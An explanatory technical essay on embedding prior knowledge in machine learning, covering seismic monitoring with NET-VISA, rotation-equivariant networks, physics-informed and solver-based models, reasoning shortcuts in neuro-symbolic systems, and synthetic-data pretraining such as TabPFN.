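The physics mainly concerns how waves travel. A standard model of the Earth's interior, in which wave speed depends only on depth, gives a wave's travel time from any event to any station. A standard curve describes how the signal weakens with distance.

The fitted part covers what the physics leaves out, such as how early or late waves tend to reach each station and how often a station registers noise. Engineers fit these statistics to events that human analysts have reviewed. The model's prior for where events happen comes from ten years of recorded earthquakes, with some probability added for every other place on Earth.

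A simplified example shows how the two parts work together. Suppose the physics predicts that a wave from a proposed event should reach a station at noon. In the fitted statistics, the probability density of an arrival r seconds from the predicted time is ½e^(−|r|). False detections occur once every 1,000 seconds on average, a density of 0.001. A detection one second after noon has a density of 0.184 if the event caused it, which is 184 times the density for noise. For a detection eight seconds after noon, the ratio is 0.17, so noise is the better explanation. The real system also compares direction and strength, and accounts for stations that should have detected the event but didn't.

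NET-VISA starts by proposing events that could explain single detections. It then reassigns detections, shifts the events' locations and times, and deletes any event that explains too little.

North Korea's third nuclear test, in 2013, suggests that using a prior based on past earthquakes carries little risk of missing a test in a quiet region. The prior for location contributed −12.7 to the event's score, but the total was still 821.5 because the detections fitted so well. Ruling out all regions without earthquakes would have meant missing the test, however strong the signals were.

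### Fewer missed events

The older system, Global Association, dates from the 1990s and has run with only minor changes since 2001. It searches a grid of points covering the Earth for combinations of detections that fit together, and experts have to tune its many settings by hand. An early version of NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association.

NET-VISA had a similar advantage in operation. Between July 2018 and July 2019, it found 86.4% of the events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, while the older system found 69.8%. NET-VISA therefore missed 55% fewer of these events (13.6% compared with 30.2%). The false alarm rate improved much less. About 53% of NET-VISA's events did not appear in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 56% for the older system.

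Analysts began that bulletin with the older system's events and then looked at extra ones from NET-VISA, so it is not a neutral benchmark. A better check used events from 2013 whose locations seismologists knew independently to within 5 kilometres. Of these, 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's results and eight only in the analysts' bulletin.

Analysts have used NET-VISA as an additional source of events since January 2018. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, compares three periods of 1,200 days and finds that the analysts' fuller bulletin, which includes small events, grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. It uses two earlier periods to help rule out other causes, such as changes in the number of earthquakes.

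Both systems use the same travel times, so these comparisons do not measure the value of the physics. The gain must come from the rest of the probabilistic model and from the search. The physics probably still reduces the amount of training data needed. For years, engineers refitted the seismic statistics every week using only the latest 60 days of reviewed events, or about 7,000 events at the 2013 rate. A system that also had to learn travel times between all parts of the Earth would presumably need far more, but someone would have to build one to measure the difference.

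In 2025 the expert group that oversees verification approved a plan to make NET-VISA's events the starting point for analysts in provisional operations, according to CTBTO (2026). The approved version uses long-term statistics. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes fitting these to about five to ten years of data to make detection more consistent. That is 30 to 60 times as much data as before, so the system still benefits from more data despite its built-in physics. The built-in physics does make the system easier to change, because engineers can replace the fitted statistics without changing the travel times.

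### What a rotated molecule should do

Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. If we turn the molecule by 90 degrees, the forces should turn with it, so a force of (3, 0) on one atom should become (0, 3). An ordinary network receives a different list of coordinates after the turn and has to learn from examples that the two sets of forces are related.

An equivariant network guarantees the relation. Its function f satisfies

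f(R·x) = R·f(x)

for every rotation R, where x is the list of atom positions. One simple way to build such a network is to compute the force on atom i as

fᵢ = Σⱼ φ(dᵢⱼ)·(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between atoms i and j, and φ is a learned function. Turning the molecule leaves every distance unchanged and turns every difference xᵢ − xⱼ. The forces therefore turn correctly, whatever φ has learned.

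This formula is too simple for real chemistry because it doesn't allow the force between two atoms to depend on the position of a third. More elaborate designs also use angles or richer geometric quantities, but they take more computation.

Engineers can also teach a model the symmetry through data augmentation, in which they rotate each training example at random and rotate the correct answer to match. This uses the same knowledge as an equivariant network, but supplies it as extra examples instead of restricting the hypothesis class.

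### Does the advantage last as models grow?

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions between solid objects. The models were given the objects at two moments and predicted their positions at a third. Gravity seems to break the symmetry, since objects fall in only one direction, so the researchers supplied the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

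One set of experiments held the training compute fixed and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant model did much better than the ordinary model when there was little data. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary model went through the data thousands of times, with new rotations each time. When the models saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference.

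The equivariant model also made better use of computation. With practically unlimited data, the best loss L at a training budget of C operations followed these curves:

ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268, equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary model's across the tested budgets, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. By the first formula, the ordinary model would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. Some of this advantage may disappear in practice because the operation counts are theoretical. Two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently.

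The exponents, 0.268 and 0.236, determine whether the gap grows or shrinks. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the results are equally compatible with a gap that eventually closes and one that never does. If the exponents were exact, the ordinary model would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested.

In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, the gap grew. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples of molecules to predict energies and forces. These are the exponents they found, with the increases in compute or data that each one implies for halving the loss:

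| Network | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 55 times | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| Equivariant, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| Equivariant, using higher-order geometry | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

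The data columns apply when only data is limited. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same general pattern when they measured training time on identical hardware, which answers the common objection that equivariant networks are slow.

They conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales, but the table supports a narrower claim. The last three networks all respect rotations, so symmetry alone can't explain why their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. They differ in how much geometry they can express. Raising the order of the geometric features in the last design also improved its exponent, although every version was equivariant. The exponent changes much less between the network without symmetry and the simplest equivariant one, and even those two differ in other ways.

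The network without symmetry may also have been a weak baseline in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison. They left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable as the models grew, while Brehmer and colleagues used transformers both with and without built-in symmetry. This difference and the different tasks could each explain part of the disagreement.

Teaching the symmetry through training left the compute exponent unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for wrong answers on five rotated copies of each molecule, which made training take six times as much compute. In another test, they used only 1% of the data and repeated it 100 times. Augmentation stopped the ordinary network from overfitting, but the best equivariant network's lead still grew as compute increased.

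### When there is very little data

Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) found in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* that built-in symmetry doesn't always help most when examples are scarce, even though the network doesn't have to use any of them to learn about rotations. Their method gives each atom its own axes, which turn with the molecule. Positions measured along these axes stay the same under rotation, so an ordinary network can process them without breaking the symmetry. If every atom gets the same random axes instead, the method becomes data augmentation. This makes the comparison between built-in symmetry and augmentation unusually fair, because both versions have the same architecture and settings.

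The equivariant version improved faster as the training set grew, but with the smallest training sets the augmented version sometimes had the lower error on the two molecular properties tested. Random rotations may discourage a network from memorising a small training set, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The experiment does show that a correct restriction can fail to give the best results with few examples.

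### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods eventually beat built-in human knowledge. People often cite AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, as an example. Brehmer and colleagues note that its developers found no benefit from an equivariant design, so they chose a network that was not equivariant and trained it with data augmentation.

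AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that a leading system doesn't need symmetry built into its architecture. Its developers still relied on the knowledge that rotating a molecule doesn't change it, but they moved that knowledge into the training data through augmentation.

Sutton's argument implies that the unconstrained model should eventually catch up, and the scaling studies test this more directly. It didn't catch up in either study, but both used far less compute than the largest training runs. Brehmer and colleagues' biggest compute budget was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of 2024. Sutton's argument also concerns research effort, which scaling curves don't measure. Engineers have spent years making ordinary transformers fast and stable, and a specialised design has to compete with the results.

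### An equation as a penalty

Many physical systems obey a known equation that is more specific than a symmetry. One example is the power-grid generator that Kang and colleagues used to compare their three learners. The angle δ of its rotor relative to the grid follows

M·δ″ + D·δ′ + B·sin δ = P,

where δ′ and δ″ are the angle's speed and acceleration, M is the rotor's inertia, D is the damping, B is the strength with which the grid pulls the rotor back, and P is the mechanical power supplied. The rotor behaves much like a weight on a spring with friction.

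A physics-informed neural network takes a time t as input and outputs the angle δ(t). Its training loss combines N measurements with K checks of the equation:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (δ(tᵢ) − measured angle at tᵢ)² + λ·(1/K) Σₖ r(sₖ)²,

r(s) = M·δ″(s) + D·δ′(s) + B·sin δ(s) − P.

The residual r is zero wherever the network's curve obeys the equation. Software can calculate the derivatives exactly from the network, so r can be calculated at the times sₖ without measurements there. If M and D are unknown, training can adjust them along with the weights. Logical rules can also be added as penalties of this kind.

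Such losses can be hard to minimise. Suppose P is 0 and the rotor starts at an angle of 1 and swings back and forth. The constant δ = 0 also satisfies the equation, so a network's output can drop from 1 to 0 almost immediately and stay there. This breaks the equation only during the drop, so the penalty is small if few of the times sₖ fall there. If there are also few later measurements, little in the loss pushes the network towards the real oscillation.

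If the equation's term has much larger gradients than the measurements' term, training mostly improves the fit to the equation and does little to improve the fit to the data. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this imbalance can lead to wrong solutions, and that training is especially difficult when a system oscillates rapidly or combines very fast and very slow changes. Researchers have proposed adjusting λ during training, which helps with the imbalance.

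### An equation as part of the program

A differentiable solver makes the equation part of the computation. It starts from the rotor's angle δ and speed ω and calculates their values a short time h later:

new δ = δ + h·ω,

new ω = ω + (h/M)·(P − B·sin δ − D·ω).

Repeating these steps predicts a whole trajectory. The program also calculates how each prediction would change if M or D changed, and training uses this to adjust the constants.

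Suppose M = 1, P = 0 and h = 0.1, and the rotor starts at δ = 0 with ω = 1. The predicted speed after one step is 1 − 0.1·D. If an engineer measures 0.95, D must be 0.5. One accurate measurement is enough because D is the only number left to learn. If the measurements were noisy, the engineer would need more of them, but still far fewer than to learn an arbitrary curve.

The solver also works for new starting angles and changes in power, because its equation applies to them too. The physics-informed network might need retraining for each new start or input, so Kang and colleagues left it out when they tested whether they could use the learned models to design a controller for the generator.

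The solver produced controllers very close to those calculated from the true constants. But a network built only on the assumption that some differential equation governs the generator did almost as well, with control settings within 0.36% of the correct ones. Knowing the exact equation improved control only slightly in this case. The generator has only two changing quantities, so its equation is fairly easy to learn. The exact equation might help much more in a system with hundreds of them.

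### Weak comparisons and doubtful equations

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* reviewed 212 studies on predicting faults and wear in machines, and found that methods with built-in physics consistently predicted better than conventional baselines. However, most of the methods were specific to one problem, and the studies focused heavily on lithium-ion batteries and bearings. The review also found too little evidence for some other claimed benefits, which include better generalisation and interpretability.

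A gain over a baseline means little if the baseline is weak. A fair test would include the same network without the physics, tuned just as much, and the method that engineers already use. For the generator, that could be a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a system's state and constants from noisy measurements. Kang and colleagues mainly compared their three learners with one another, so their results don't show whether any of them beats a Kalman filter. NET-VISA beat the system that analysts actually relied on, which is a more practical test, but that system was two decades old.

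Built-in knowledge is riskier in biology, where researchers often have only part of an equation or aren't sure it applies. An equation for bacterial growth may work in one nutrient broth and fail in another. Even a valid physical symmetry can be wrong for some tasks. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A network should therefore treat mirror images as the same when it predicts energy, but not when it predicts which proteins occur in a cell.

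A wrong equation imposed as a penalty with a fixed weight λ keeps distorting the result no matter how many measurements there are, just as a wrong prior with a fixed weight does in an AI model. An engineer could lower λ as data accumulates, but would then need enough data to get a good result without the equation.

When only part of an equation is known, a network can learn the rest. Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate proportional to its concentration x, and other processes that nobody has modelled also affect it. A hybrid model would be

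x′ = −a·x + g(x),

where a is the clearance rate and g is a network. This may predict very well with less data than a network alone, but it doesn't determine a. If the true process is x′ = −x, the model fits perfectly with a = 1 and g(x) = 0, and equally well with a = 0 and g(x) = −x. A doctor who read the clearance rate from the second model would conclude that the body never removes the drug. Penalising large values of g would favour the first model, but that only helps if the unmodelled processes really are small.

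## Do logical rules give learned concepts the right meaning?

The drug model with an unknown part could predict perfectly and still give the wrong clearance rate. Logical rules allow the same kind of error. A network can satisfy every rule people supply, answer every question correctly, and still attach the wrong meanings to the concepts in those rules.

In a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, a network maps an image to probabilities for named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and hand-written rules then map the concepts to an answer, such as "stop". This resembles a concept bottleneck, except that people write the second step instead of training it. Engineers usually label only the answers, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. They rely on the rules to tie the word "pedestrian" to actual pedestrians. Tying symbols to what they stand for is an old problem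 in AI, known as *symbol grounding*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys when rules succeed at this and when they fail.

### How an answer trains a concept

The standard test uses pairs of handwritten digits, and the only label for each pair is its sum. Suppose the pictures show a 1 and a 2, so the label is 3. Let p₁(d) and p₂(d) be the probabilities that the network gives to digit d for the two pictures. Addition then gives

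P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)·p₂(3) + p₁(1)·p₂(2) + p₁(2)·p₂(1) + p₁(3)·p₂(0),

and training minimises −ln P. Say the network is torn between 1 (60%) and 7 (40%) for the first picture, and between 2 and 5 (50% each) for the second. Only 1 + 2 makes 3, so P = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The quickest way to raise P is to move probability from 7 to 1 and from 5 to 2. The network therefore gets a lesson in reading both digits, although nobody labelled either of them.

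At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of 10%, and this example shows only that neither digit is above 3. Other pairs rule out more possibilities, and the sums can determine every digit if the network classifies each picture separately and in the same way. Let f(d) be the digit it assigns to pictures of d. Two pictures of d have the sum 2d, so f(d) + f(d) = 2d, and therefore f(d) = d.

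Using fewer digit labels can mean that more examples are needed to reach a low error. Marconato and colleagues report a bound by Wang and colleagues in which the sufficient number of pairs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in reading digits. Halving the allowed error then takes about four times as many pairs, compared with about twice as many examples in the counting bound for direct labels.

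Systems differ in how they make the rules trainable. DeepProbLog computes the sum above exactly. The semantic loss uses a similar sum as a penalty during training, and the trained network then predicts answers without the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

### Twenty-six wrong ways to obey a traffic rule

Now take the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. There are four possible situations:

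| True situation | Correct answer | Concepts the network can report and still be right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |

If the network always reports the same concepts in the same situation, it follows one of 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. Of these, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 give the correct answer every time. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are *reasoning shortcuts*. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports a red light whenever the car has to stop.

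More data would not help. All 27 mappings have the same loss however often each situation appears in the training set, even though the rule is complete and the labels contain no errors. Locatello's theorem establishes a similar limit for learners without labels, but this learner has both labels and a correct rule.

Restricting what each part of the network sees helps rule out unintended meanings. Suppose one detector sees only the people in the scene and the other sees only the traffic light. When there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the car must go, so both detectors must stay off. When there is only a pedestrian, the car must stop and the light detector is still off, so the pedestrian detector must turn on. The same argument applies to the red light, so only the intended mapping remains.

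This solution needs somebody to separate the objects first, either by drawing boxes around them or by using an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. It also needs varied data. If pedestrians in the training pictures appear only at red lights, the pedestrian detector can miss every one of them without causing a wrong answer.

A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never predicting that the "if" part is true. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network trained with the semantic loss satisfied this rule by never calling an upside-down 6 a 9, and it recognised none of the upright 6s. Takemura and Inoue's own method, which writes the rules as a matrix, recognised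 92.3% of the upright 6s.

### When a shortcut does harm

A shortcut is harmless if people need only the answers and the conditions stay the same. It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the concepts. Suppose a network classifies every pedestrian as a red light. A car using it still stops for pedestrians in ordinary traffic. Engineers then install the network in an ambulance and add a rule that the vehicle may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When a person steps into the road, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, and the rules, applied correctly, let the ambulance drive on.

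The same network gives misleading explanations. After stopping for a pedestrian, the system would give a red light as the reason, even though there was none. This differs from concept leakage, where a unit encodes something in addition to what its label names, because here the label itself can be false.

This problem also affects formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian, but the proof needs a definition of "pedestrian", and in these systems the definition is a trained network. If that network swaps pedestrians and red lights, the engineer has actually proved that the car stops at red lights. A proof about a system with named variables is therefore only as reliable as the match between the names and what the variables represent. This is a serious difficulty for Russell's plan to verify such systems.

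Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, trained models on sums of two even or two odd digits, then tested them on pairs with one of each. An earlier method that had no labelled digits read 27% of the digits correctly and got 5% of the sums right. On small Sudoku boards, the same method correctly judged 76% of the boards as valid or invalid but read only 32% of the digits correctly, which nobody could have inferred from its accuracy on the boards.

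### What decides whether shortcuts exist

Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts with a formula. Let g be a true situation, β(g) the answer that the rules give for it, and α(g) the concepts that the network reports. The number of shortcuts is

(number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

This number depends on four things. The rules determine β, the data determine which situations g the condition covers, and the network determines which mappings α are possible. The loss can add conditions, such as requiring that the picture can be rebuilt from the reported concepts.

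As in the driving example, a sufficiently flexible network can learn the wrong concepts, even from unlimited data, whenever the rules give the same answer for different combinations of concepts. But a theorem shows that if the count is zero, every network that reaches the best possible loss has the right concepts, at least in the situations that the training data cover. The theorem assumes that each picture has definite concepts, that these determine the answer, and that the system can't become certain of an answer by spreading probability over combinations with different answers. DeepProbLog meets the last condition.

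The number of possible mappings grows quickly with the number of concepts. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 mappings, and three allow 8⁸, or almost 17 million. Counting the shortcuts among them is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that even checking whether a set of rules excludes all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the paper uses a logic solver to search for a second mapping that satisfies the rules.

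They also show that a few labels can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose a network must assign the names 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of picture, A to D, using each name once. The only rules are that A and D add up to 3, and that B and C do too. Eight mappings from pictures to names satisfy these rules. Learning that A is 0 forces D to be 3 and leaves two mappings, and then learning that B is 1 leaves one.

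Checking that no two concepts can be swapped doesn't ensure that the rules give each concept the right meaning. Suppose the rules say only that green changes to yellow, yellow to red, and red to green. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but replacing green with yellow, yellow with red, and red with green all at once breaks none. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking pairs is not enough, using an arithmetic example with the same structure.

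A zero count also depends on its assumptions. Another test, MNIST-Half, gives four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If every digit must have a different name, these sums determine all five digits. But a real network can give two digits the same name, and then three mappings fit the sums, including one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on this test. Their method and NeurASP, an older system built on a logic solver, each classified 41.1% of the digits correctly. This is almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s among the test pictures, so both systems apparently learned those two digits and took shortcuts on the rest. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 makes the intended mapping the only one that fits, but training may still not find it. With that sum, NeurASP rose to 97.4%, while Takemura and Inoue's method reached only 68.3% and needed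 two more sums to reach 99.5%.

Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1% and DeepProbLog at 0.2%, however many sums the researchers added. Takemura and Inoue's paper is probably describing ordinary training failures when it attributes these scores to difficulty in escaping shortcuts, because a shortcut satisfies the rules and these systems appear to have broken them. A system that calls every picture 0 scores about 19.1%, but it breaks the rule 0 + 1 = 1. A system that scores 0.2% must misread nearly all the 0s, which breaks 0 + 0 = 0.

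### Adding tasks

One remedy is to train the same network on several tasks, so that a wrong mapping has to survive all of them. Suppose the training data contain only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, and the network reads each picture separately. These are the numbers of mappings that fit:

| Labels for the two pairs | Mappings of the four digits that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
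| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

Exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues overlook these shortcuts when they write that the sum and product together leave only the intended mapping.

Better coverage can also rule out unintended mappings. When sums are the only task, adding the pairs (5, 5) and (5, 3) to the training data reduces the 60 mappings to one. Extra tasks, however, require extra labels, and in a field like driving it may be hard to think of a natural task that separates the concepts.

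### One labelled picture per concept

The most obvious remedy is to label concepts directly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried using only one labelled picture per concept. Their network converts every picture into a list of numbers, and the list for the labelled picture serves as the concept's *prototype*. The probability that a picture shows a concept falls as the squared distance between the picture's list and the concept's prototype grows. For example, if only 4 and 9 are possible, and a picture's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, the probability of 4 is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 88%. Training on the rules then pulls each picture mainly towards prototypes that are already near it.

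They compared this with other remedies on a version of digit addition whose training pairs leave many shortcuts open. The scores are F1 for the digits, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best:

| Remedy | Extra cost | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Rebuilding the picture from the concepts | A second network | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
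| Rewarding even use of all digits | Very little | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labelling every 4 and 9 | Many labels | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Even use and labels | Many labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | Many labels and a second network | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | One label per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In theory, rebuilding the picture should stop a network from giving different digits the same name, although it can't stop the network from swapping names between digits. In this experiment it didn't, and the networks used only about three of the ten names. Prototypes were the only remedy that worked in all three systems, and they also needed few resources.

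Much of the improvement may come from the labelled pictures. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained ordinary networks on the same pictures and more than 150 altered copies before introducing the rules. With DeepProbLog, these networks scored 0.55 on the digits. On a test with coloured shapes they scored 0.91, close to the 0.94 for prototypes and far above the 0.25 for DeepProbLog alone. Prototypes also need a labelled example of nearly every concept. When one concept in the shapes test had no labelled picture, their score fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

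Galván-López and colleagues repeated the digit test with prototypes and the semantic loss. Digit accuracy averaged 85% over ten runs, compared with 98% in the original paper, and it varied widely because the network still learned shortcuts in some runs. Their own variant lists combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules, weights them by closeness to the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. It averaged 96% on the digits and got 93% of the unfamiliar sums right.

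These successes involve digits and simple shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 real dashcam images with 21 concepts each, and the F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. The spread between runs (0.13 to 0.15) was larger than that gain. Prototypes work when pictures of the same concept look alike, but pedestrians vary much more than handwritten 4s. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison of remedies, none of those listed, including direct concept labels, has prevented all shortcuts on these driving pictures.

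### Systems that report their own ambiguity

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least warn people which concepts to distrust. The method *bears* trains five to ten concept networks and rewards them for finding different mappings that all give correct answers. The networks will agree about a green light if the rules allow only one meaning for it. When the input shows a pedestrian, some will label it a pedestrian and others a red light, so their average will show high uncertainty. This takes several times as much training but requires no concept labels.

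An ordinary predictor can't easily represent such uncertainty, because most designs give each concept a separate probability. Suppose the picture shows only a pedestrian, and the system can't determine which of the two names is right. It should give 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only", so that it always stops. But two independent probabilities of 50% would also imply a 25% chance that neither is present, and so a 25% chance of "go". NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so each can depend on the earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, its uncertainty estimates are as good as or better than those of *bears*.

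These methods leave the meanings as ambiguous as before, but they reduce the amount of labelling needed, because people can label the concepts with the highest uncertainty and skip the ones on which all the mappings agree.

### Do large pretrained models escape?

A large model trained on captioned images probably has some notion of a pedestrian before it is given any traffic rules. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to act like two of the remedies, since captions are a kind of concept label and also pose many tasks. But they also cite evidence that such models misidentify some basic visual concepts. Stein and colleagues had language models invent concepts and write a program to solve a task. The models sometimes produced poorly grounded symbols, yet the program still gave accurate answers.

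Whether pretrained models take reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question. The theory covers systems with a separate concept step and fixed rules, and a language model has neither. A model that learns its own rules can also go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. Even accurate concept labels don't guarantee that such a model learns the right rules.

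A pretrained network is still a better starting point for a neuro-symbolic predictor than random weights. If it begins with the intended mapping, none of the other 26 has a lower loss, so training on the traffic rule doesn't push it towards them. For the same reason, training won't correct errors left over from pretraining. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in a red coat for a red light, the answer is still "stop" and the loss is still zero.

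## Can artificial data that carries knowledge replace real data?

Rules and equations guide a network while it learns from real examples. People can also turn their knowledge into examples by writing a program, called a generator, whose output reflects what they know, and training a network on that output. Unlike the random rotation of molecules, this method needs no real examples to start from, so a generator can produce as much data as the available computers can process. Researchers have tried this with tables and with language.

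### Invented patients and Bayes' rule

Suppose a doctor knows that a new drug helps either 80% of patients or 20%, and considers both equally likely. The drug has helped both patients who have taken it so far. Two successes have a probability of 0.64 if the drug helps 80% of patients and 0.04 if it helps 20%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it helps 80% is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. The chance that it helps a third patient is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 76%.

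A network can learn to give this answer without using Bayes' rule. A generator picks one of the two rates at random, simulates three patients and hides the third result from the network. In a million simulated trials, about 340,000 begin with two successes, and the drug helps the third patient in about 260,000 of those. The network's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the hidden result. For these trials, its average loss is lowest when the probability it gives to success matches the simulated frequency, 260/340, or 76%.

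Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved this for any generator. If D is a dataset and x is a new case with a hidden answer y, then

average of −log q(y | x, D) = average of H(p(· | x, D), q(· | x, D)).

Here p is the exact Bayesian prediction, with the generator as the prior, and H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q equals p. Anyone who can write a program that samples from their beliefs can therefore train a network to approximate Bayesian predictions, even when nobody can calculate the exact ones. Such a network is called a prior-data fitted network. It is trained only once, and then takes each new dataset as an input while its weights stay fixed.

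Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, a standard way of modelling smooth curves. When the exact answer was known, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it. In a harder version without an exact solution, the network was more accurate than a standard sampling method and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster.

### A generator of causes and effects

TabPFN applies this method to ordinary tables, such as a list of patients with their test results and diagnoses. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe a generator that contains no medical facts, only general beliefs about how tables come about. It works in four steps:

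1. Draw a random causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects.
2. Give each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and add some noise.
3. For each row of the table, feed random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and let the effects follow.
4. Pick some nodes as columns and one as the answer to predict, then add realistic flaws, such as missing values.

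TabPFN trained on about 100 million of these tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. A user then gives it a real table with some answers missing, and it predicts them all in one pass.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. It needed 2.8 seconds on average and beat every competing method, even when the others had four hours of tuning. On a scale that sets the best method on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0, TabPFN scored 0.939, and CatBoost, the strongest competitor at default settings, scored 0.752. This scale can make small differences look large. With half the rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method did with all of them, so on tables of this size the generator's knowledge helped roughly as much as doubling the real data.

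The current version, TabPFN-3.5, came out on 14 September 2026. It handles up to a million rows, according to the developer's own report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The company's documentation, Prior Labs' *Models*, recommends at most 6,000 columns and sets a limit of 20,000, though a table can't always reach the row and column limits at once. Members of the TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first on all seven benchmarks in the report. On TabArena, one of the seven, the best member won 96% of comparisons with the strongest conventional method, but only 57% with the strongest competing pretrained model.

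The network also seems to retain some information about the generator's causal structure. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a trained decoder can extract causal information from the middle layers of the 2025 version of TabPFN. As with a probe, this doesn't show whether TabPFN uses that information.

### Errors that more invented tables can't fix

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of these networks into three kinds. Context error arises because a small table leaves the answer uncertain, even under exact Bayesian inference. Amortization error is the gap between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. Prior error arises when real tables differ from those the generator produces.

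Pretraining controls only the amortization error, which is already small. Hülskamp and colleagues trained a network on data from a fairly realistic generator, and its answers came very close to a good reference answer from a slow sampling method. The remaining errors were mostly in situations that the generator rarely produces. Larger models did not eliminate these errors, and separately trained networks still gave different answers. Averaging several networks helped, but it can't correct an error that they all share.

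The drug example shows why prior error is harder to deal with. Suppose the drug helps 50% of patients, a rate the generator never produces. After 100 patients, the network will usually assign nearly all the probability to a single rate, either 80% or 20%. Training on another billion invented trials would only bring its output closer to the exact Bayesian answer, which is wrong in the same way.

TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, has met this problem with real tables. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained table models on less tidy data, such as tables where the model must predict for a hospital or period that is absent from the training rows. Prior Labs reports that even the best of these models did worse than well-tuned conventional ones on such data and on very large tables. The company then changed its generator to produce more of this less tidy data,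 along with tables with more columns and categories.

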